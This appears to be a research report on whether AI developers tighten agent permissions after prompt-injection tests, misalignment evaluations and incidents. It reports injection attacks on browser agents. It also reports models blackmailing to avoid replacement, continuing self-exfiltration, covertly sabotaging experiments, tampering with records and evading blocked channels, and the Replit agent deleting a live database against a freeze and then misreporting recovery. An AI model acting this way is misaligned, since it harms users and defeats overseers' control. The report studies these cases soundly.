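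Two months later, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI announced a security update that it said was "prompted by" a new class of attacks its own automated testing had found. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding the model when it succeeded. The model proposed an injection, ran it in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the injection before trying again. In one case it planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and the agent did so when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply.

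OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent against these attacks and strengthening unspecified safeguards around it. It did not publish the attacks' success rate before or after these changes, or announce any change to the agent's permissions. It continued to recommend logged-out mode for tasks that did not need the user's accounts, and left the choice to the user. The finding is therefore explicitly linked to changes in the model and its safeguards, but not to any documented change in what the agent could do by default.

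The following February, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the company reduced the agent's "laziness" so that it would persist with tedious tasks such as going through hundreds of emails. OpenAI then scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* describes a replacement browser in ChatGPT that can download files, which the Atlas agent could not do. OpenAI presents the replacement as a more capable product that builds on what it learned from Atlas. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* describes the move as part of a wider set of changes to ChatGPT. Based on these two accounts, this report rates the looser rule on downloads "no link found". Demand for a more useful browser probably prompted the change.

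OpenAI's published tests from this period are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat found that the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section on known attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services.

### Claude in Chrome, 2026

Prompt-injection success rates kept falling as Anthropic released new models. VentureBeat found in Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that 31.5% of attempts on the browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But in a more general test of Opus 5 by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts.

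Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the renamed extension was available on every paid plan. Claude previously needed approval for its actions, but a classifier now reviews them, as in Claude Code's auto mode, and blocks any that do not match the user's request. Users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. On a help page, Anthropic lists "Automatically approve" as the default in the side panel for Cowork, its agent for general office work.

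Anthropic had retired the test it developed for the pilot because its newest models resisted every attack in it. Professional red-teamers supplied stronger attacks for the replacement. Without extra safeguards, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the new classifier and "probes", which scan web content for likely injections, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

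Anthropic wrote that its defences "give us the confidence" to release the extension generally and that the added classifiers make it possible for Claude to act more autonomously. It cited the test results as evidence that these protections work. Anthropic thus explicitly linked the results to both the wider release and the change in approvals, though it attributed the approval change more directly to the classifier than to its score. Both changes loosened a limit. Among these launches, the approval setting is the only new default permission that a developer explained using injection results, and under it Claude asks the user for approval less often.

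The replacement test also casts some doubt on the November 2025 decision to give many more people access. Anthropic had supported that decision with a 1.4% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 with its best safeguards. Under the stronger attacks, the same model with the strongest safeguards from that November had a rate of 16.7%. Anthropic had also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading method, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a harder test in November might have supported a different decision. The 0% rate from 2026 could also rise under stronger attacks.

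### When a rate is needed

Developers could design most of these restrictions without measuring attack success rates. They can decide that an agent should ask before it sends money, or that it needs more supervision on a bank's website than on a recipe site, mainly by considering how bad a mistake would be and whether the user could undo it. OpenAI sorted actions for Operator this way. An attack success rate is also a poor guide to which sites to block, because it combines attacks with very different consequences.

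Rates are more useful for removing a restriction than for adding one. Anthropic could justify asking for approval with a single deleted inbox, but to stop asking, it needed evidence that such a deletion would rarely happen again. This would explain why the documents connect rates to wider access and fewer approvals more often than to new limits. A company also has a commercial reason to publish a rate that supports a launch.

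When developers did tighten a product in response to a finding, they usually changed parts users do not see, such as the monitor in Operator or the model in Atlas. These fixes are quick and do not interrupt users.

### Why overreach is harder to trace

Even so, the record for prompt injection is better than a similar record for overreach is likely to be, because the tester writes the malicious instruction and knows what would count as success. If the agent forwards confidential emails to the attacker, the user clearly didn't want that. With a request to "clean up old branches", the grader first has to decide what the user meant.

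A lower rate of successful prompt injections is always better, because users gain nothing from an attack, although an oversensitive monitor may stop harmless work. A lower rate of unrequested actions is a less clear goal, since an agent can also take too little initiative.

Companies also have long experience with attackers. Their security teams find a weakness, fix it, tell customers and look for the next one, and OpenAI described its work on Atlas in these terms. A company can therefore report a vulnerability and its fix together without much embarrassment, because an outsider would be to blame for an attack, whereas there is no outsider to blame when its agent deletes files on its own initiative.

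### Whether prompt injection measures propensity

The objection to using these cases at all is that an injection rate measures how vulnerable an agent is, and an agent can be easy to deceive without being inclined to do harm. For example, it might forward emails only when an attacker tells it to. The ChatGPT agent results support the objection, because the same model resisted 99.5% of attacks in one test and 67% in another, so the score depended heavily on the attacks.

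OpenAI's classification of prompt injection in the Operator card is unclear. OpenAI first distinguishes a "misaligned" model, which makes a harmful mistake, from a "misaligned" website, which attacks the model. A few pages later, it calls prompt injection a category of model mistake.

The injection rate arguably measures propensity. The agent could have ignored the email, and in many trials it did. When testers give different models the same attacks, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, a large difference in the rate probably reflects the models. The models may differ in their tendency to treat any text on the screen as an order, a disposition that training can change. They may also differ in their skill at recognising a trick, which is closer to a capability, and testers cannot separate the two from the rate alone.

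A prompt-injection test can count as a propensity test if propensity is defined broadly, but it measures an agent's tendency to obey an attacker, whereas overreach and sabotage can happen without one. Anthropic's decision to reduce approvals in Chrome is good evidence that a company will change a default in response to a security test, but only weak evidence of what a company does after it finds that its agent exceeds instructions when nobody is attacking it.

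## Findings of blackmail, deception and sabotage, May 2025 to mid-2026

Some of the most publicised tests of AI agents involve no attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. A month later, it reported the same behaviour in other developers' models. Anthropic responded mainly by changing how it trained its models and advising customers to be careful. In Claude Code's changelog for the rest of 2025, Anthropic never gave these findings as a reason for tightening a default permission.

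### The Claude Opus 4 system card

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports Anthropic's first broad "alignment assessment", a search for hidden goals, deception, sabotage and similar tendencies. In one group of tests, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The company's emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Opus 4 and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic told the model to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term.

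In 84% of runs, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the values differed. Earlier Claude models also blackmailed, but less often. When Opus 4 had other options, it preferred to email pleas to the decision-makers. In this test, Anthropic deliberately removed those options, so the model could only blackmail or accept its replacement. The 84% rate is therefore a poor guide to how an office assistant would ordinarily behave.

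Anthropic also reported what it called "high-agency behavior" in Opus 4. In scenarios where the user was involved in serious wrongdoing and the model had command-line access and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and the police. In one transcript, it found evidence that a simulated drug company was falsifying trial data. The user had asked only a simple, loosely related question, but Opus 4 emailed regulators and a news outlet before the user could intervene.

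To compare models, Anthropic had an AI auditor hold 414 conversations with each, playing the user and simulating tool results. A classifier looked for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 cases for Opus 4 (14%), 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 could well be due to chance, although Anthropic noted that Opus 4's actions were often more extreme.

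Anthropic connected these cases to a milder behavior. When a user asked for one specific change to some code, Opus 4 tended to clean up the surrounding code as well. Claude Code's users were likely to encounter this overreach. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available on May 22, 2025, and introduced Opus 4 in the same release.

### Anthropic's response at launch

The assessment led Anthropic to change Opus 4 before release. Early versions were far too willing to follow harmful instructions and would help plan terrorist attacks when prompted. Anthropic changed the training several times, partly by restoring a dataset it had left out by accident, and judged the problem largely fixed. The outside evaluator Apollo Research had tested one of these early versions and found that it deceived people so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed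 most of Apollo's results to the same tendency to follow harmful instructions.

Another problem largely remained in the released model. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue. Anthropic found that its ordinary training did little to discourage this and added a targeted fix only very late. It relied on its own security to prevent a real escape, and that security did not affect customers' settings.

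In response to the high-agency finding, Anthropic advised users to be cautious about inviting bold action in ethically questionable situations. It announced no new confirmation step for either finding. Overall, it judged that the model's behaviour was not a "major new risk", because Opus 4 showed no consistent harmful goals, generally preferred safe behaviour and was bad at acting on harmful goals unnoticed. When Anthropic told the model to carry out a harmful side task in secret, it never got past a monitor that could read its reasoning, but succeeded in 19% of attempts when the monitor could not.

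Opus 4 launched with stricter safeguards than earlier models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Press coverage described these safeguards alongside the blackmail result, but they were not a response to it.

### Sixteen models at a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study of what it called "agentic misalignment", in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to pursue its goals. The study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each played "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. In the espionage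 scenario, a supposed competitor asked it for confidential defence blueprints.

The researchers varied whether Alex was threatened with replacement and whether it had a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was abandoning. They ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows results for eight of the models.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
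|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The rankings change from column to column, which a single score would not show. GPT-4.1, for example, never blackmailed anyone when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, but almost always leaked the blueprints when its goal conflicted with the company's. With both pressures removed, the models behaved properly in every run except one, in which Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information.

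Telling Opus 4 not to misbehave reduced its misbehavior but did not prevent it. When Anthropic added instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, the model's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was in a test. This weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but does not refute it, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

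The researchers acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial. They had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and had closed off the harmless options. They had also put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails, which may have prompted the models to use both. They knew of no such misbehavior in real use of any company's models. They still recommended that people approve any action with irreversible consequences, that companies consider how much information an agent needs, and that developers be careful about giving agents strong goals.

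### Claude Code after the findings

Human approval of irreversible actions is a product control that Anthropic could have imposed in its own products. Claude Code already asked permission before many actions, so following the advice would have changed it less than an email agent that could send messages without approval. The agents in the study were more like something a customer might build with Anthropic's model than a product Anthropic sold, and customers decide what needs approval in the agents they build.

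The changelog for the following months records some changes that loosened permission controls and others that tightened them. On June 2, 2025, Anthropic reduced "unnecessary" permission prompts and fixed a bug that sometimes stopped users from skipping all permission checks in non-interactive use. On August 11, it let users require confirmation every time Claude used a tool of their choice. In September it fixed two security flaws in the checks on shell commands, and on October 20 it released a sandbox for those commands on Linux and Mac. On November 14 it stopped requiring approval for more git commands that it considered safe.

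None of these entries mentions blackmail, sabotage or high-agency behaviour. The August rule resembles the advice in the June study because it gives a person the final decision on an action. But the rule was optional and could apply to any tool, and a user who had had trouble with a deployment script would also have wanted it. The August rule and the October sandbox are therefore rated "timing only".

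The rating for default permissions is "no link found" for both the blackmail and the high-agency findings. It covers the Claude 4 system card, the June 2025 study, and changelog entries from May 22 to December 17, 2025 and from October 30 to November 10, 2026. It does not cover the changelog between those periods or Claude Code's documentation on permissions and security. Default permissions did change between those periods, mostly becoming looser. For example, Anthropic extended auto mode to its Pro plan in May 2026.

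### Retraining the models

Anthropic addressed blackmail mainly through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They favoured the third explanation. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had used ordinary chats without tools. They suggest that when the model could act in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

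Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, produced a similar improvement. This was more encouraging because these examples looked so different from the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

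The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. This is clear progress on that test, but Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training examples. Anthropic did not train its later models on those scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of general improvement, although their training data may have included discussion of the blackmail test.

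There is also direct evidence that recognising a test affects how a model behaves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, still far below the rates of mid-2025.

### New failures in 2026

Lynch and colleagues, who include some Anthropic researchers, accept that the company has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for other failures in newer models and found four kinds. For three of these, they ran a fixed scenario 20 times with each model and had another model grade the transcripts.

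In the covert sabotage scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run, it put a file of zeros where the training program would load it instead of the approved data. The experiment appeared to finish normally, and Gemini reported success. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Several often intervened without permission but told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

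The fraud scenario tested whether an agent would help a company founder hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's investors from his laptop, even though he had told it to stop.

In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a different model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When they told Opus 4.8 that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When they said that the opposite label would have that effect, it was wrong in only 3.3%. The stated consequences evidently influenced its answers. This is relevant to developers that use one model to review another, although a classifier that approves shell commands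 would not normally be told that its decisions will affect training.

The remaining case involved a simulated Anthropic that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the problem with its managers, who told it to drop the matter. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Finally, it gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies. OpenAI had warned of this kind of workaround in its 2023 paper on governing agents.

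These rates do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers searched for interesting failures and developed each scenario against particular models. A low score may only mean that they did not find the version of a scenario that would have made a given model fail. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers propose the scenarios as a basis for safeguards but do not link them to any new permission in a product.

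### Monitoring agents inside the company

*OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews the coding agents OpenAI uses internally and flags actions that depart from the user's intent or break company policy. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the checks happen after the agent has acted, although the article calls the monitoring "real-time", and OpenAI hopes a faster system could eventually check actions beforehand.

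OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. No real session triggered the most serious alert, which covers behaviour such as consistent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI said the monitor caught every case that employees reported separately. This is reassuring, but the count would not include scheming that both the monitor and employees missed.

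The monitor reviews OpenAI's own employees' agents, so it does not change what a customer's agent may do by default. Similarly, Anthropic's sabotage risk reports concern the risks of the company's own use and release of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also includes "high-stakes misalignment risks" among the subjects assessed under the company's safety framework. The "no link found" rating does not apply to the sabotage risk reports.

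### Whether these findings should narrow defaults

The main argument for relying on training is that the behaviour is rare outside artificial scenarios. Without a threat or a conflict of goals, the models in the June 2025 study almost always behaved properly. Interrupting every customer to guard against this behaviour would produce many unnecessary prompts, and users who approve nearly everything might not notice the one that mattered.

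A permission prompt also shows only an action, which may look harmless. In the Gemini sabotage case, a user would have seen a request to create a file in a folder the agent was allowed to use. To refuse it, the user would have had to know how the training program chose its data. A prompt would not help in the fraud case, because the founder who wanted the action would be the one approving it.

Blackmail is a poor example of this problem because the threat is in the text of the email, so anyone who had to approve the message could spot it by reading. The agents in Anthropic's scenario could send the email because they had permission to send anything. Limiting that permission would prevent the blackmail whatever the model's motive.

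Limits can also protect users while a developer works on a better model. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Sonnet 4.5, which had a near-zero blackmail rate, came out in late September. During those four months, Anthropic could have required approval for irreversible actions or disabled the option to skip permission checks when Claude Code ran Opus 4. Imposing such a rule on customers who built their own agents would have been harder.

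A developer that narrows an agent's defaults until a finding is "resolved" would need to say in advance which result would justify lifting the restriction, and test for that result with scenarios the model had not seen in training. If a zero on the blackmail test were enough, Anthropic could have lifted such a restriction in October 2025, well before researchers found the newer failures. Waiting for every related failure to disappear might mean never lifting it.

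Training was a reasonable main response to the blackmail finding, since nobody had seen the behaviour in real use and an ordinary coding session gives an agent little opportunity for it. The high-agency finding was a stronger reason to add a product control. The mild form of that behaviour, changing more code than the user asked for, appeared even when the agent wasn't prompted to be bold, and a product can detect it by comparing the edits with the request. Anthropic responded to that finding by advising users, and was still reporting overreach when it released Opus 4.6 the following year.

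## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Two months after Anthropic released the Claude 4 models, Replit's coding agent, which was built on one of them, deleted a customer's live database. The customer complained publicly on July 18, 2025. Two days later, Replit's chief executive announced several changes, and the most important one reached new apps the next day. Replit said publicly that the changes were a response to the incident, so the case is a useful example of how a failure in real use changes a product control.

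### What the agent did

Replit lets people build and publish software by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. Its agent writes the code, sets up the database and tests the result. On May 23, 2025, the company announced that the agent now ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried the agent in July and posted about it almost daily. At first he loved it. The AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Register, quotes him as calling Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used" on July 17. He had spent more than $600 on top of his subscription in three and a half days.

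Lemkin wrote in a July 18 post, quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, that the agent had deleted his production database the day before. A production database holds a published application's data rather than test data. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, which he called a "code and action freeze". SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had ignored a further instruction to show him all proposed changes first. SaaStr also reports eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. In The Register's article, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings in a video about other failures, including a database of 4,000 invented people, so they may have concerned something else. Either way, he had clearly not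 authorised the deletion.

The deletion is better established than the reason for it, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. The agent wrote this afterwards, in answer to accusing questions such as "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?", which Tom's Hardware quotes. A language model can answer such a question with a convincing confession whether or not the confession describes what led to the command.

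The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature had worked after all. Fortune reported that he recovered the data "manually", which may be a loose description of the rollback. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

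Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The false statement about recovery may therefore have been a confident guess, not a deliberate deception. Lemkin's other complaints are harder to explain this way. He wrote that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and lied about a test result.

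### What Replit changed

In his July 20 post, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. Replit had started separating development and production databases over the weekend "to prevent this categorically", as NDTV quotes him. He also announced that the agent would get access to the company's documentation and that Replit was working on a mode for planning and chat only. He reminded users that they could already restore a project from a backup with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund.

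Replit released the separate databases on July 21, in beta for new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blog posts. Until then, an app had used the same database for building and for serving customers. *A Safer Way to Vibe Code* (2025), an anonymous blog post that closely follows Replit's announcement, describes a checkbox, ticked by default, that created a separate production database when the user first published an app.

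According to the same blog post, existing apps would be migrated automatically over the following few weeks. In the meantime, Replit redesigned the database screen to make development and production databases easier to tell apart, as it announced in its *August 1, 2025* changelog entry. The new labels alarmed at least one customer, who wrote in a forum thread titled *Development Database?* that live customer data appeared under the heading "Development Database" and that no production database was visible. Another user replied that only the screen had changed so far.

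On December 5, Replit made its new database system the default for all new apps, according to its *December 05, 2025* changelog entry. In its documentation page *Development and production databases*, Replit explains that the system automatically creates a production database when a user publishes an app whose development database contains data. The agent can read the production database through a copy but cannot change it. Users whose development database is still on the older system must turn on a production database themselves in the publishing settings. Replit still tells users how to check whether their app uses one database for both development and production. The first version of the control took days, but Replit did not shut down the old databases that copied apps shared with their originals until June 8, 2026.

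The other changes came more gradually. The agent gained access to the documentation by August 1, and Replit's *August 8, 2025* changelog entry lists suggestions to roll back. Plan mode arrived on September 5, 47 days after Masad's post. Users have to select it. Replit's *September 5, 2025* changelog entry describes it as a way to ask questions and prepare a to-do list before switching to "build mode". The entry does not mention the incident.

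Replit named the incident earlier, in a July 29 post. According to Plushcap's summary of that post, the separate databases, restoration features, documentation access and upcoming chat-only mode were meant to prevent a case like Lemkin's. Together with Masad's post, this shows that Replit explicitly linked the database separation to the incident. The separation was a product control that tightened a limit and became a default for new apps. Replit also linked plan mode to the incident, since Masad promised it in reply to the complaints about the code freeze, but plan mode added an option and did not change the default.

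The rating for a link to an evaluation finding is "no link found", based on Masad's post as quoted in the press, Replit's changelog entries of August 1, September 5 and December 5, 2025, and Replit's database documentation.

### Whether Replit had already planned the separation

Replit probably planned to separate development and production databases before Lemkin lost his database. Plushcap also summarises an undated Replit post on safe vibe coding, which announced this separation along with a security scan and a history of each app's versions. The post probably comes from May, two months before the incident. Replit (2025) introduced a security scan and a similar history feature, called "time travel", in its changelog of May 16, and titled that release's launch video "Safe vibe coding on Replit". The changelog doesn't mention separate databases, so that feature was apparently not ready.

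Users had also been asking for the new database arrangement since at least January 2025. The speed of its release suggests that Replit had started work on it before the deletion, because a company is unlikely to design, build and release such a change in one weekend.

If so, the incident affected when the control was introduced more than how it was designed. Masad's explanation can still be true, since a public failure can lead a company to prioritize a plan it has left unfinished for months. But a company under criticism also has a reason to present work already under way as a response to the critic.

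According to the undated post, Replit was also confining its agent with an operating-system sandbox to stop it from accidentally erasing important files. The company had thus foreseen accidental deletions, but a sandbox around files does not protect a database that the agent can reach over an authorised connection.

### What each control would have prevented

With separate test and production databases, the agent could have run the same command and destroyed only test data. This protection works regardless of why the agent runs the command, because the agent lacks permission to change the production database.

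Even with the databases separated, the agent's work can affect live data. When a user publishes an update, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the production database. If the agent has removed a column of customer addresses during development, publishing could delete the real addresses too. Replit now flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a copy, and waits for approval. Users may also approve this prompt out of habit, though it appears less often than a prompt before every command would.

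Separate databases would not have enforced the code freeze either. On July 20, Lemkin tried another freeze and reported that the agent broke it within seconds. Plan mode would have let him discuss the project without asking the agent to build anything, but only if he chose the mode, and the protection would have ended when he switched back. SaaStr also doubted that the mode would "truly enforce code freezes".

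A planning mode also protects more when the harness enforces it than when it relies on the model to follow instructions. *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode* (tessl, 2025) describes Continue.dev's version, which restricts the agent to read-only tools. Replit's September announcement explains what its plan mode is for but not how Replit prevents changes.

Rolling back to a checkpoint limits the damage after a deletion. It worked for Lemkin, who might have panicked less if the agent had been given the documentation on rollbacks. But a rollback discards everything since the checkpoint, including good work and any new data in the same database, and it cannot recall an email or retrieve leaked information. Giving the agent the documentation addresses its bad advice about recovery but does not change its permissions.

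### Why incidents lead to quick changes

Lemkin was a named victim with an audience, who could describe what he had lost, show screenshots and ask what Replit would do about it. A system card may report that a model took a surprising action in 9% of simulated conversations, but no customer is waiting for a response. Replit also had a lot to lose by staying silent, because it advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding".

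Masad's public promise of separate databases put pressure on Replit to deliver them, because customers and reporters could check whether it had. Developers rarely promise changes in response to a test result, and when they do, they tend to promise a better model, which is harder for outsiders to check than a new setting.

The incident also showed that the agent had permission to change a database it did not need to change during development. Replit could remove that permission without finding out why the model ignored its instructions. When a test finds deception in many different situations, the developer has no single permission to remove and is more likely to return to training, where results are slower and less certain.

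These conditions also make incidents a poor way to decide which controls a product needs. How a company responds depends partly on who is affected. Users who had asked for separate databases months earlier did not get them within a weekend, and a less prominent customer than Lemkin might have received only a reply from support. A single incident also can't show whether the agent deleted databases in one project in a thousand or one in a million. And the response tends to fit the last accident. Replit quickly cut off the agent's access to the production database, but its fix for the broken code freeze came weeks later and was optional.

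A good evaluation could have found the same problem before a customer did. Testers could have given the agent a project under a freeze, connected it to a database of invented customers, and counted how often it changed anything. Even one deletion would have justified separating the databases, so Replit would not have needed a precise rate.

### How far the comparison goes

Replit's quick reaction is weak evidence about how companies treat evaluations, because Replit builds on other companies' models and publishes no system card of its own. There was no published finding about how its agent tends to behave, so Replit had none to act on or ignore.

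Anthropic had published findings about Sonnet 4, the underlying model, including a count of its surprising, high-impact actions in simulated conversations. Replit adopted the model the day after its release and could have treated these findings as a warning. But the simulations did not use Replit's harness and could not have shown that Replit's development and production data shared a database, which only Replit could fix. Anthropic could have trained its next model to respect a freeze more reliably, which would have helped every customer but could not have guaranteed that the model would always comply.

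Fortune, TechTarget and The Register did not mention a response from Anthropic in their reports on the incident, but the company could have responded later or dealt with Replit privately. TechTarget's journalist made their own comparison between the deletion and Anthropic's June 2025 study of blackmail and leaks. According to tessl, Anthropic released Claude Code's plan mode the month before the incident, so it would not have been a response to Lemkin's case, although it also stops the agent from making changes while the user is planning.

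If Anthropic or another frontier developer later cited the case as a reason for a control, the citation should appear in that company's announcements or release notes. The file deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and by Google's agents can be compared more closely with evaluations, because OpenAI and Google also publish safety tests of their own models.

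## Destructive-action tests and sandbox defaults in coding agents, May 2025 to May 2026

Replit protected live databases by putting them where its agent could not change them. A coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer needs a similar barrier, because the files it should edit are on the same disk as the files it should leave alone. OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It already did so before November 2025, when OpenAI began publishing scores for how well its coding models avoid destroying data. OpenAI responded to evidence of destructive behaviour by changing the model's training and the harness's instructions, but it did not change the default permissions.

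### How the local sandbox works

When Codex runs a command on a user's computer, the operating system limits what the command can do. On a Mac, Codex uses a built-in feature called Seatbelt. For Linux, OpenAI's system cards from this period list seccomp, which restricts what a program can ask of the system, and Landlock, which restricts which files it can reach. The limits also cover any program the agent starts. If Codex runs a test script that tries to delete a folder outside the permitted area, the system blocks the deletion, even if nobody has read that line of the script.

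In the default mode, Codex can edit files in its workspace, normally the current project's folder, and run routine commands there without asking. It has no network access. If a command fails because it needs more access, for example to download missing software, Codex can ask the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. Users can also choose a read-only mode, in which every edit and command needs approval, or switch off both the sandbox and the prompts. A newer option sends some approval requests to an automated reviewer, which does not check actions the sandbox already allows.

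OpenAI says in its documentation that the sandbox reduces "approval fatigue", because Codex no longer has to ask about every low-risk command, and that users can rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions. The sandbox therefore restricts what the agent can reach but lets it do more without approval, so it is hard to call it simply tighter or looser than constant prompts.

### The sandbox and the first score

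The local sandbox was already the default on Mac and Linux when OpenAI published its card for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. As with the cloud version, OpenAI gave prompt injection as one reason for cutting off network access. It also said that limiting edits to the workspace would prevent unauthorised changes to files outside the user's project. The limit on edits addresses overreach, but OpenAI cited no test result for it, and the card contains no test of destructive actions.

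The first published score came nine weeks later, on November 18, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which describes the test as new. OpenAI may have seen its agents delete things long before then, but it did not give this as a reason for the sandbox. The rating is "no link found", based on the Codex system cards from September, November and December 2025 and February 2026, and on the sandbox documentation.

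One default did become stricter soon after the first score. In November, Windows users could try an experimental sandbox or run the Linux version. By December 18, Codex used a sandbox by default on Windows as well as on Mac and Linux, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI did not say why. The experimental version already existed when the score came out, and OpenAI also advertised better performance on Windows in the December card, so it was probably finishing its Windows product rather than responding to the score. This change is rated "timing only".

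### From 66% to 88%

The blogger thezvi wrote in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that "destructive action avoidance" had improved from 66% to 76% to 88%. The first two figures match OpenAI's cards, but the three models were not consecutive releases.

| Model | Score | Where the score appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | November 2025 card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | November 2025 card |
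| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | November 2025 card |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | December 2025 card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | thezvi's account of the February 2026 card |

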